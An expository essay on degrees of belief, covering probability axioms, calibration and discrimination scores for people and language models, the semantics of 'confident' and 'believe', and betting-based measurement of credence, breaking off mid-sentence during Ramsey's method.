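# Degrees of belief: how they are represented, and how calibrated credences are elicited from people and language models

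## What is a degree of belief, and when is it calibrated?

A degree of belief is how confident someone is that a claim is true. Philosophers and decision theorists call it a credence and usually represent it by a number from 0 to 1, where 0 is certainty that the claim is false and 1 is certainty that it is true. Doctors, weather forecasters and intelligence analysts report these numbers, or use words like "probably" instead, and other people act on them. Language models now give similar reports. A user who asks how reliable an answer is may be told "fairly confident" or "85%". How much to trust such a report depends on what it expresses and on how often claims reported at that level turn out to be true.

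### Credence and the probability axioms

Suppose Maria is packing for a walk and thinks it will probably rain. She is sure enough to take a coat but not to stay at home. We can represent that attitude with a single number, a credence of 0.7 in rain. The number describes her state of mind, so a friend who has seen a later forecast may have a credence of 0.2 about the same afternoon without either of them having reasoned badly.

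Most theorists add a standard of rationality, which is that a person's credences should obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* states them for propositions, treated as sets of possible situations. Write W for the set of all situations under consideration, and A and B for any two claims:

- Pr(A) ≥ 0. No claim has a probability below zero.
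- Pr(W) = 1. A claim that holds in every situation has probability 1.
- Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B), if A and B cannot both be true.

Under these axioms, the probabilities of rain and no rain must sum to 1, because the two exclude each other and cover every case. Maria's 0.7 for rain therefore commits her to 0.3 for a dry afternoon. A claim can never be more probable than something it entails, so her credence in rain with thunder cannot exceed 0.7. The axioms do not determine whether 0.7 was a sensible number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them as a norm that people often break, not as a description of how people think.

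### Coherence, calibration and discrimination

A set of credences is coherent if it satisfies the probability axioms. Someone who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain is incoherent, and a bookmaker could sell that person a pair of bets that together lose money whatever the weather. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that coherence can be checked without knowing what happened afterwards. Coherence is also little evidence of accuracy. In their example, a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% is coherent but almost surely wrong.

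Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, illustrate it with a diagnostic system. If the system is calibrated, then among all the patients to whom it assigns a 70% probability of a disease, about 70% have the disease. In symbols, let X be the patient's data, f(X) the probability that the system states, and Y the outcome, 1 for disease and 0 for none. The system is calibrated if

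E[Y | f(X)] = f(X),

that is, if the average outcome among cases with a given stated probability equals that probability. Calibration belongs to a body of reports. A single forecast of 0.7, followed by rain, is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its numerical level. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.52 before every wet day and 0.51 before every dry day discriminates perfectly, since anyone who knew this habit could tell from the forecast whether it would rain.

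Coherence, calibration and discrimination can each occur without the other two. In a town where it rains every other day, a forecaster who gives 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to dry weather every evening is coherent, but is not calibrated, because it rains only half the time, and does not discriminate, because the forecast is the same before wet and dry days. A second forecaster judges three claims each evening: that it will rain tomorrow, that it will not, and that the sun will rise. Two of the three come true every day, so a forecaster who gives 2/3 to each claim is perfectly calibrated. This forecaster is incoherent, however, because the numbers for rain and no rain sum to 4/3, and does not discriminate, because true and false claims get the same number. A third forecaster gives 0.9 to whichever of "rain" and "no rain" will prove true and 0.8 to the other. This forecaster discriminates perfectly,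 but is incoherent, because each pair sums to 1.7, and is not calibrated, because the claims given 0.8 are never true.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) describes a less contrived case that recurs throughout the study of language models. A model answers 30% of questions correctly and reports 30% confidence in every answer. Its calibration is almost perfect, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

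### Three scores, worked on ten answers

Suppose that a quiz player answers ten questions and states a confidence of 0.9 on five of them and 0.5 on the rest.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

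Here N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is 0.01 for a right answer at 0.9, 0.81 for a wrong answer at 0.9, and 0.25 for any answer at 0.5. The ten squared errors add up to 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.10, so the Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.21. Lower scores are better, and a player who always said 0.5 would score 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a player gets the best expected score by reporting their actual credence.

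Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at calibration only. It groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share right in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number nₘ of answers in its bin m:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Both bins in the example have a gap of 0.1, so ECE is 0.1.

Discrimination has its own measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The name comes from a graph, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the number more simply as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counted as half a win:

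AUROC = Pr(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ Pr(p_right = p_wrong)

Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 of them, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 3. A tie counts as half, so AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

It helps to see what happens to the scores if the answers stay the same and only the reports change.

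| Confidence on the two groups of five | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 (as stated) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 (the observed shares) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 (the overall share) | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |

Replacing the stated numbers with the observed shares removes the calibration error and leaves AUROC unchanged. Grimbly notes that no recalibration that keeps the order of the answers can change AUROC. Saying 0.7 every time also brings ECE to zero, but removes all discrimination. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) observes that the Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. Here, the player's ability to tell better answers from worse ones improves the score by 0.01, but miscalibration worsens it by the same amount, so the result is no better than a constant 0.7.

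Statisticians call the gain from telling answers apart "resolution", and ECE does not measure it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of reading a model's confidence and found ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to rank them. But a signal based on consensus in the model's behaviour had more than double the resolution of the confidence the model stated in words. Each signal's pooled ECE came from different questions, which weakens the comparison, though the last two rows of the table show how easily signals with similar ECEs can differ in resolution.

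ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all ten of the quiz player's answers go into one bin, average confidence and the share right are both 0.7, so ECE falls from 0.1 to zero, even though the player is still too confident at 0.9 and not confident enough at 0.5. Very narrow bins can overstate the error instead. A bin that holds one answer has a share right of either 0 or 1, so a single answer at 0.7 shows a gap of at least 0.3 even if the player is perfectly calibrated. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains that more bins give a finer picture until each holds too few answers to estimate anything. Chatterjee and Barber show that, for models whose outputs vary continuously, no method can reliably estimate the true error without some assumption about the data. Papers also bin answers differently, so a small difference between their ECEs means little. Grimbly uses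 fifteen bins with equal numbers of answers, while Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%.

ECE also hides the direction of the error, because the formula takes absolute values. Michael and colleagues therefore report average confidence minus accuracy as well, which is positive for overconfidence. On a task of predicting people's age at death, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.085 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.063. GPT-4o was overconfident, with average confidence of 59.8% and accuracy of 54.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4 was underconfident, with average confidence of 49.8% and accuracy of 54.0%. The signed measure can be zero even when confidence is miscalibrated, as it is for the quiz player, whose two errors cancel.

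### From next words to answers

All of these scores need a confidence for each answer, and for a language model an obvious candidate is the probability it assigns to the answer. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The system picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should be a very likely next token, and "Darwin" should be very likely after "Charles". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "Charles" had a probability of 0.8 and "Darwin"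 then had 0.95, the full name would have a probability of 0.76.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model until its token probabilities fit an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes the usual steps, in which developers train the model first on instructions paired with good responses, and then with rewards that raise the probability of responses people prefer. Newer models also learn through rewards to write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps with problems that take several steps, but it makes token probabilities harder to interpret, because each one depends on all the text so far. If the reasoning concludes "so it must be Darwin", the token "Darwin" in the answer will have a probability close to 1, even if the earlier steps were weak.

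Wagner and Abend argue that the probability a language model assigns to the word "Darwin" and the probability that Darwin is the right answer are different quantities. One reason is that the model divides its probability between different wordings for the same event, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads". Another is that writers do not mention facts in proportion to how common they are. Language models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because few people write that a banana is yellow.

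Wagner and Abend's main argument is that a model's token probabilities depend on what it is trained to do. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model trained on faithful reports of its tosses would produce "heads" with probability 0.6. A model rewarded for each correct guess should produce "heads" every time, since that guess is right most often. Its token probability would then be 1 even though the chance of heads is still 0.6 and nothing went wrong in training. They conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model state it in the answer, where 0.6 is the correct answer. They concede that current models often state such probabilities badly.

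The argument shows only that the two quantities can differ, not that token probabilities carry no information about truth. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that models before post-training are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Each option in these questions is represented by one letter, so the problem of rival wordings hardly arises. The paper also reports that instruction tuning and training on human preferences damage this calibration even when accuracy improves, which is roughly what we would expect from the coin example.

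### State, report and accuracy

When a person or a model reports 90%, the report is distinct from the state behind it and from how often such reports prove correct. A weather forecaster may have a credence of 0.6 in rain but announce 0.9 so that people take umbrellas. If it rains on 60% of such days, the forecaster's credences are calibrated but the announcements are not. If a different forecaster has a credence of 0.9 on such days, and an editor who has studied the records prints 0.6 instead, the printed forecasts are calibrated even though the forecaster is still overconfident.

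Researchers can observe the confidence a language model reports and, where they know the answers, count how often the model is right. The internal state behind the report is harder to observe. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that stated confidence depends both on whether a model registers its own uncertainty and on whether it puts that uncertainty accurately into words. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses that may or may not correspond to beliefs. Brier scores, ECE and AUROC all compare reports with outcomes, so good scores on all of them would not settle whether a model has credences.

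## How does ordinary language express strength of belief?

People usually report their confidence in words, saying that they believe it will rain, that they are confident it will, or that they are more confident of rain than of snow. Linguists who study meaning describe such a sentence by its truth conditions, which are what the speaker's state of mind must be like for the sentence to be true, whether or not it rains.

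### Belief without degrees

The standard semantics for "believe" goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. A person's beliefs rule out some ways the world could be and leave others open. Suppose Ann believes that it is raining and has no view on whether the shops are open. Among the possible worlds compatible with everything she believes, the shops are open in some and shut in others, but it is raining in all of them. Write Dox(Ann, w) for the set of worlds compatible with everything Ann believes in world w. Then:

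"Ann believes that p" is true in w if and only if p is true in every world in Dox(Ann, w).

In *Strong beliefs, weak commitments* (2019), Koev raises two objections to Hintikka's definition. First, English speakers say that someone "partially believes" or "fully believes" a claim, or believes it more strongly than someone else does, but the word "every" in the definition doesn't allow for degrees. If Ann believes both that it is raining and that she has two hands, both claims are true in every world in the set, and nothing in the set represents her greater confidence about her hands. Second, the definition doesn't specify how confident Ann has to be to believe something, because it selects the worlds by what she "believes", the word whose strength is in question.

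### A scale and a threshold

Linguists already had a theory of words that come in degrees, such as "tall". It starts with a measure function, which assigns each person a height. "Mary is tall" compares her height with a standard that varies with the context, since a tall ten-year-old may be a short basketball player. "Mary is taller than Beth" compares two heights and needs no such standard. "Confident" enters into the same constructions ("very confident", "too confident", "as confident as"), so it is natural to give it a measure function too. Let conf(Ann, p) be Ann's degree of confidence in p. Then:

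- "Ann is confident that p" is true in context C if and only if conf(Ann, p) ≥ standard(C).
- "Ann is more confident that p than that q" is true if and only if conf(Ann, p) > conf(Ann, q).

If Ann has confidence 0.3 that it will rain and 0.1 that it will snow, she is more confident of rain than of snow, but in most contexts she is not confident of either. No word in "Ann is confident" refers to a standard for how much confidence is enough, so many linguists assume that the sentence contains an unpronounced element, called POS, that supplies one.

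The standard for being confident need not be above one half. *Confidence Reports* (Cariani, Santorio and Wellwood, 2024) gives the example of Clara, who thinks the Warriors have a 49% chance of winning the NBA finals and no other team has more than a 3% chance. In a conversation about which team has the best chance, it seems true that Clara is confident the Warriors will win, even though she thinks it slightly more likely that they won't. A surgeon who gave a patient a 49% chance of surviving an operation could hardly claim to be confident that the patient would survive.

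These truth conditions do not require degrees of confidence to be probabilities. *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities* (2024) keeps the truth conditions but challenges the further claim that degrees of confidence are probabilities.

### Ordered states of confidence

The measure-function account suits the adjective "confident" better than the noun "confidence". "Ann is more confident that it will rain than that it will snow" seems to mean the same as "Ann has more confidence that it will rain than that it will snow". But in the standard theory, an adjective such as "tall" comes with its own measure, and "more" only compares the values. A noun such as "coffee" has no built-in measure, so in "more coffee" a measure such as volume or weight has to come from something other than the noun. If "confident" works like "tall" and "confidence" like "coffee", then "more" has different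 meanings in the two sentences about Ann, even though they seem equivalent.

Cariani and colleagues avoid this by starting from the noun. On their account both words describe states. Ann is in many states of confidence at once, and each has a holder, Ann, and a theme, the claim it is about. Her states are ordered from the least confident to the most, and the context supplies a threshold state, written s* here, at which the states that count as "confident" begin. With ≽ for "at least as high in Ann's order as", the truth conditions become:

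- "Ann is confident that p" is true if and only if there is a state s with holder Ann and theme p such that s ≽ s*.
- "Ann is more confident that p than that q" is true if and only if there is a state s with holder Ann and theme p such that μ(s) > μ(t), where t is her state with theme q.

The measure μ belongs to the meaning of "more", not to that of "confident" or "confidence", so "more" can have one meaning throughout. The plain form needs only the order and the threshold, not a measure or POS. Cariani and colleagues concede that their account of the adjective's comparative is a roundabout way to get a result that the standard theory gives directly.

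μ only has to preserve the order of the states, giving a higher value to any state that is strictly higher than another. If Ann is more confident of rain than of snow, the values 0.9 and 0.1 represent this just as well as 0.51 and 0.50, because such comparisons rank her beliefs without fixing a number for any of them.

Speakers disagree more about the plain forms. If a weather forecaster is 20% confident of rain, hardly anyone would say that the forecaster "is confident that it will rain", but some people accept "has confidence that it will rain", as if it meant "has some confidence". Cariani and colleagues doubt that it means this, because saying that the forecaster does not have confidence that it will rain does not imply that the forecaster's confidence is zero. They allow that "has confidence" may require a lower degree of confidence than "is confident", as "warm" requires a lower temperature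 than "hot".

Differences in threshold also explain how "confident" relates to "certain". "Ann is confident that the dress is blue, but she isn't certain" sounds natural, while "Ann is certain that the dress is blue, but she isn't confident" does not. If the two words share one order and "certain" has the higher threshold, anyone who is certain is also confident, but someone who is confident need not be certain. The threshold for "certain" appears to be the top of the order, because it is odd to say that Ann is certain the dress is blue and even more certain that the shirt is. "Hot" is different, since a pot can be hot and a pan even hotter. Comparatives don't depend on thresholds, which would explain why "more confident" and "more certain" mean nearly the same.

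### Confidence that breaks the probability axioms

In an experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda. Many people judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which no coherent set of credences allows, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If John is one of these people, we can truly say that he is confident that Linda is a feminist bank teller but not confident that she is a bank teller, even though he is making a mistake.

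The states-based account allows for John because it puts almost no constraint on how a person's states are ordered. His state about the conjunction can be above the threshold while his state about the bank teller is below it. The account also doesn't require a person to be fully confident of every logical truth. Hintikka's semantics does, because a logical truth holds in every possible world. A measure-function account can also allow for John if its degrees are not probabilities. Sentences like these therefore count against building the probability axioms into the meaning of "confident", but they don't favour states over measure functions.

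Some rules hold for everyone because they concern how degrees of confidence are ordered. If Aidan is more confident of wind than of rain, and more confident of rain than of snow, then he must be more confident of wind than of snow, and denying this sounds contradictory. It is less clear that any two claims must be comparable. Cariani and colleagues find it very odd, but perhaps not contradictory, to say that Gina is neither more nor less confident of rain than of snow, and not equally confident of both. Their account can allow for this with a partial order, in which some pairs of states are unranked.

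### Is "believe" weak or strong?

"Believe" also comes in degrees, but linguists and philosophers disagree about where its threshold lies. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre, in *Belief is weak* (2016), argue that to believe something is merely to think it likely. If Cr(x, p) is person x's credence in p, and θ is a threshold set by the context, usually around 0.5, the weak view is roughly:

"x believes that p" is true if and only if Cr(x, p) > θ.

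The most intuitive evidence for the weak view is that people can say "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure". If the view is right, a speaker whose credence in rain is 0.8 believes that it is raining but isn't sure, so both halves of the sentence are true. "It's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds much worse, which fits Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre's further claim that asserting something requires more confidence than believing it.

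Some argue that "believe" and "think" are weak words, and conclude that the strong "full belief" of many philosophers is not the everyday notion of belief. *Strong belief is ordinary* (2022) objects that this conclusion needs further premises, because even if the words are weak, ordinary speakers might have a notion of strong belief and express it in other ways.

Koev puts the threshold at the top of the scale:

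"x believes that p" is true if and only if Cr(x, p) = 1.

One argument for this comes from combining beliefs. Suppose Jack spends three nights a week drunk at the pub, two sober at the pub and two drunk at home. On a given night he is probably at the pub (5/7) and probably drunk (5/7), but probably not both, since the probability of both is only 3/7. "Believe" seems to work differently. If Ron believes that Mia is attractive and believes that she will marry him, it seems to follow that he believes that she is attractive and will marry him. This inference always holds if the threshold for belief is exactly 1, but it can fail at any lower threshold, because two claims can each pass the threshold while their conjunction does not.

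Lotteries pose a problem for Koev's inference. In a draw with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. By Koev's inference, someone who believes this of every ticket also believes that no ticket will win. Koev replies that people who go by the odds alone may not sincerely believe that their ticket will lose. This reply preserves the inference, but it implies that people believe much less than they seem to.

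Another argument for the strong view compares "believe" with adjectives. If an adjective's scale has no endpoint, as with "tall", the context sets a vague standard for applying it. If the scale has a maximum, as with "full", the standard is normally that maximum, and the adjective combines with words like "completely". "Completely full" is fine, but "completely tall" is odd. "Completely believe" is also fine, and if "believe" works like "full", its standard is complete confidence.

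The scale's endpoints are less clear. Koev's 2019 paper gave "believe" a scale with both a minimum and a maximum, citing phrases such as "partially believes" and "believe 95 percent". In *An Argument for a Strong Force Semantics of Believe*, Koev relies only on the maximum and notes that "slightly believes" sounds wrong. Nine American English speakers rated percentages with "believe" on a scale from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural). The average rating was 1.3 for "believe 5 percent" and 1.5 for "believe 50 percent". Two of the nine found "believe 99 percent" fully acceptable, and the other seven rejected it. Koev acknowledges that other linguists have qualified or disputed the general link between endpoints and standards.

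If believing something means being certain of it, we need to explain why people say "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure". Koev distinguishes subjective certainty, which a person holds privately and perhaps without evidence, from objective certainty, which a speaker will back in public with evidence. On this account, "believe" refers to subjective certainty and "sure" to objective certainty, so the speaker is privately certain of rain but will not vouch for it publicly.

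The explanation depends on reading "sure" in this way. An earlier draft of Cariani and colleagues' paper treats "sure" as a synonym of "certain", which sits at the top of the same private order as "confident". On that reading, a speaker with a credence of 1 would be sure, and Koev's account would make the sentence about rain a contradiction. Koev concedes that "sure" can report private confidence, as in "I was sure that the Patriots would win, and yet they lost", so it would have to report something else in the sentence about rain.

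### Two rating experiments

The strong view implies that such hedges should sound better in some settings than others. If they contrast a private conviction with a public commitment, they should sound best when someone is making a commitment here and now. Koev, Bill and Mohammadi tested this in two online experiments in *Believe is Strong but Subjective* (2021). They took the weak view to imply no such differences, because "likely but not certain" is consistent in any setting.

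In the first experiment, 89 participants (after exclusions) rated sentences from 0, very unnatural, to 100, very natural. The researchers built 16 sentences modeled on "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" and varied each in three ways: first or third person, present or past tense, and alone or after "suppose". Participants preferred the present tense to the past and sentences that stood alone to those under "suppose", as the strong view predicts. They also rated the third person higher than the first, contrary to that view's prediction. After seeing this result, the researchers suggested that "John believes it's raining" makes people think of an occasion when John said so, which supplies the missing public setting. They count the finding as neutral because the weak view, which predicted no difference, did not predict it either.

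The second experiment, with 48 participants after exclusions, varied the question that came before the hedge. The speaker was asked either about a fact, such as whether Nike Zoom are the best running shoes, or why they had bought the shoes. In both cases the speaker stated a belief about the shoes and added "but I'm not sure". Participants found this answer more natural after the question about the fact, as the strong view predicts.

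Both results have other possible explanations. Someone who explains a purchase and then casts doubt on the explanation has given a poor answer, whatever "believe" means. The researchers also didn't make the same changes to matching sentences with "likely". If "I think it's likely to be raining, but I'm not sure" also sounds worse in the past tense or after "suppose", the pattern isn't specific to "believe". The participants judged how natural sentences sounded, and nobody asked them how confident a person has to be to count as believing something. The ratings are a problem for the simplest version of the weak view, but they are only indirect evidence that believers have a credence of 1.

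### Full belief as loose speech

Moss (2019), in *Full Belief and Loose Speech*, explains why belief seems to require certainty, and why people can still easily say they believe something without being certain of it. Moss compares talk about belief with talk about the time. "Jones arrived at 3:00" usually conveys only that Jones arrived at about three. Similarly, "Jones smokes" conveys that it is close to certain that Jones smokes, and "Smith believes that Jones smokes" is true if Smith is close enough to certain for the purposes of the conversation. A credence of 0.9 may be enough. Moss notes that those who prefer to interpret "Jones smokes" strictly can keep much of the account by treating "believes" as loose instead.

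Moss compares saying that you believe it is raining but aren't sure with saying "That space is empty, but it's not a vacuum". Taken strictly, an empty space is a vacuum, but people apply a stricter standard to "vacuum" than to "empty", so the sentence is fine. They likewise apply a stricter standard to "sure" than to "believe". On the weak view, a speaker who believes it is raining but isn't sure could have a credence of 0.6. On Moss's view, the speaker would usually need a credence much closer to 1, and on Koev's it must be exactly 1.

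Adding "fully" to the hedge helps to separate these accounts. "I fully believe it will rain, but I'm not sure" sounds contradictory. For Moss, "fully" removes the looseness, as "exactly" does in "exactly 3:00". A defender of the weak view can say that "fully" moves the threshold to the top of the scale. The sentence is harder for Koev to explain, because Koev's definition already puts plain "believe" at the top. If the speaker is only contrasting private certainty with public commitment, "fully" should make no difference. In the later paper Koev suggests that words like "fully" may remove imprecision. But that would mean people can use plain "believe" of someone a little short of certain, which is much of what Moss proposes.

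People also use "believe" for guesses. Suppose Smith looks at a jar of jellybeans and guesses that it holds 354. It can be natural to say that Smith believes there are 354 jellybeans, although Smith's credence in that exact number must be far below one half. Koev's definition would require Smith to be certain of it. The weak view can lower its threshold when there are many alternatives. For Moss, Smith's state is close enough to certainty in the one respect that matters here, because it makes 354 the best guess. Moss's account is flexible enough to fit Clara and the Warriors as well, but Moss denies that any simple rule fixes how close is close enough, so it is hard to say in advance which belief reports would count against the theory.

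The preface paradox tests all of these views on a larger set of beliefs. An author has researched and believes each claim in a long book, but also believes that the book contains a mistake. If there are 300 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. On the weak view, the author believes each claim but doesn't believe that all of them are true. On Koev's view, an author who believes each claim has a credence of 1 in the whole book, and so can't also believe that it contains a mistake.

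Moss answers with an analogy. Someone in a cinema thinks, "There are three hundred people here." Five minutes later one more person walks in, and the thought still seems correct. The earlier and later thoughts are consistent because "three hundred" meant "about three hundred" both times. They contradict each other only when someone considers them together and reads both as exact counts. The author's beliefs are consistent in the same way, as long as each means "this is almost certainly true". If the author instead takes every sentence as a claim to certainty, they must give up at least one of the beliefs.

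## How can choices and comparisons give belief a number?

Comparisons of confidence put a person's beliefs in order but don't give them numbers. Decision theorists still say that Maria has a credence of 0.7 in rain, and they use that number in calculations. There is no number in Maria's head, just as there is none in the air of a warm room. Readings of 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same temperature, and we understand both because we know which facts about temperature the two scales represent. In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, Elliott (2024) asks which facts about a person a credence represents. This is a different question from how to find out a particular person's credences.

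Credences must record more than an order to guide decisions. Suppose Maria can choose between getting £1 if it rains and getting £2 if it doesn't. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, values an option by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If Maria's credence in rain is 0.7 and every pound is worth the same to her, the first option is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 and the second 0.3 × 2 = 0.60, so she should take the first. If her credence is 0.6, the options are worth 0.60 and 0.80, so she should take the second. In both cases she thinks rain is more likely than not, so the order of her beliefs is the same. Elliott uses a similar choice to argue that a ranking alone is not enough.

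In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey judged the strength of a belief by how far a person would act on it. He rejected strength of feeling as a measure because people often take their firmest beliefs for granted and feel nothing about them. But actions depend on desires as well as beliefs. If Maria takes a coat, she may think rain is likely, or she may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. Bradley (2004) explains in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that any method based on choices has to separate beliefs from desires.

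### Betting prices

One way to separate them is to offer a prize whose value we think we know, such as money. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability around bets of this kind. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, set out the usual definition. A bet on a claim A costs C and pays S if A is true and nothing otherwise. The bet is fair for a person who would be equally willing to buy it or sell it at that price. That person's degree of belief in A is then

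cr(A) = C/S.

If Maria would either buy or sell, for 70p, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.7.

Betting prices that break the probability axioms expose a person to a guaranteed loss. Suppose someone prices two bets at 0.60 each, one paying 1 if it rains and the other paying 1 if it doesn't. They will pay a bookmaker 1.20 for both bets and get back 1, losing 0.20 whether or not it rains. If they price each bet at 0.40 instead, the bookmaker can buy both from them for 0.80 and collect 1, so they again lose 0.20. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

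The same trick works against someone whose prices don't add up across different claims. Suppose a bettor prices a win for the horse Argo at 0.3, a win for Bella at 0.2, and a win for either at 0.4. The bookmaker sells the bettor the first two bets for 0.50 in total and buys the third from the bettor for 0.40, so the bettor is down 0.10 before the race. The result can't change that, because if Argo or Bella wins, the bettor collects 1 on one bet and pays out 1 on another, and if neither wins, no bet pays out.

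De Finetti's coherence theorem generalises these examples: a person's prices are safe from a Dutch book if and only if they are the values of a probability function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* starts from the half known as the Dutch book theorem, that prices which aren't the values of a probability function expose the person to a sure loss. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that the other half is easier to prove, by considering expectations. If every price equals the bet's expected payout under a single probability function, then every combination of bets has an expected gain of zero. A combination that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain, so no such combination exists.

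### Do bets define credence or measure it?

The theorem is about prices, so it applies to belief only if people's prices match their credences. Ramsey thought that betting was a sound but inexact way to measure belief. An extra pound means less to someone who already has many, and some people enjoy gambling while others dislike it. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain who hates gambling may refuse to pay more than 50p for the £1 ticket, and may have no fair price for it.

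The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that such cases rule out defining credence by betting. De Finetti also worried that people do not value money in proportion to its amount, and that they may have reasons to hide their opinions from a bookmaker. Eriksson and Hájek observe that these worries make no sense if credence is defined as the betting price, because then the price could not misstate it.

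Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, takes the same observation as evidence that de Finetti never meant to define credence by bets. De Finetti did write of an "operational definition", but he explained it as a criterion for measuring probability, and he described a person's opinions as something we observe indirectly through decisions. He later changed the method of measurement, and Berkovitz finds no sign in the texts that de Finetti meant this to change what probability is. On this reading, bets are a way to measure credence, and the measurement is inaccurate when a person is reluctant to gamble.

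Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out that offering or making a bet can change how likely the claim is. This problem would remain even if everyone valued money equally and had no feelings about gambling. Suppose Ann is 90% confident that she will fall asleep by midnight. If she had money on it, she would lie awake worrying, and her chance would be only 50%. She should therefore pay no more than 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if she is asleep by then, although her credence is 0.9. Ramsey had noticed the difficulty, and compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge that disturbs the field.

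The offer of a bet may also give you information. If a stranger at a racecourse wants to sell you a bet on Argo, you may suspect that the stranger knows something bad about the horse. If the stranger wants to buy one, you may suspect that they know something good. There may then be no price at which you would both buy and sell. Rabinowicz and Eriksson also describe a bookmaker who will reveal which side you must take only after you have agreed to the bet. This offer doesn't change your credence, since you don't know which outcome the bookmaker's information favours, but accepting at odds that match your credence would still be unwise.

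Bets on a person's own actions have the opposite problem, because too many prices can be acceptable. Suppose Ann would go for a run only if she were paid more than £10. She will pay £60 for a bet that pays £100 if she runs, because she can run and gain £40. She won't pay 60p for a bet that pays £1, because 40p isn't worth a run to her. The ratio of price to payout is 0.6 in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether she accepts.

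Rabinowicz and Eriksson conclude that a bet on A is acceptable, roughly, when

C/S ≤ P(A would be true if I made this bet, given that I have the opportunity to make it).

The right-hand side equals the person's plain credence in A only if neither the opportunity nor the bet makes a difference to A.

Those who think bets only measure credence can reply that every measuring instrument has a limited range. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that a thermometer's range is known, whereas a suspicious offer could in principle distort a bet on any claim. This objection is serious for a general theory of credence but less so in practice, because an experimenter can reduce the distortion by letting a random draw set the terms of the bet, as some payment schemes do.

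Another reply is that the disposition to bet is real but disappears when someone tries to observe it. Similarly, a live wire with a circuit breaker is disposed to conduct electricity when touched, even if the breaker would cut the current at the first touch. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this attractive, but they doubt that a disposition exists if something usually interferes with it. We could also imagine a double of Ann in another world who bets on what happens in ours, so that the bet can't keep Ann awake, but the offer could still give the double information. We also can't tell which imaginary bets would give the right answer unless we already understand what Ann's credence is.

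### Ramsey's method

Ramsey's own method uses a person's preferences among prizes and gambles, which need not involve money, to work out both how much the person wants each prize and how likely they think each claim is.

First we need a claim that Maria thinks exactly as likely as not. It should also be "ethically neutral", Ramsey's term for a claim whose truth makes no difference to how much she wants anything else. A coin's landing heads is a good candidate. Suppose that Maria would rather go to a concert than to the cinema, but is indifferent between "concert if heads, cinema if tails" and "cinema if heads, concert if tails". Write u for how much she values a prize and h for her credence in heads. If she goes by expected utility, her indifference means that

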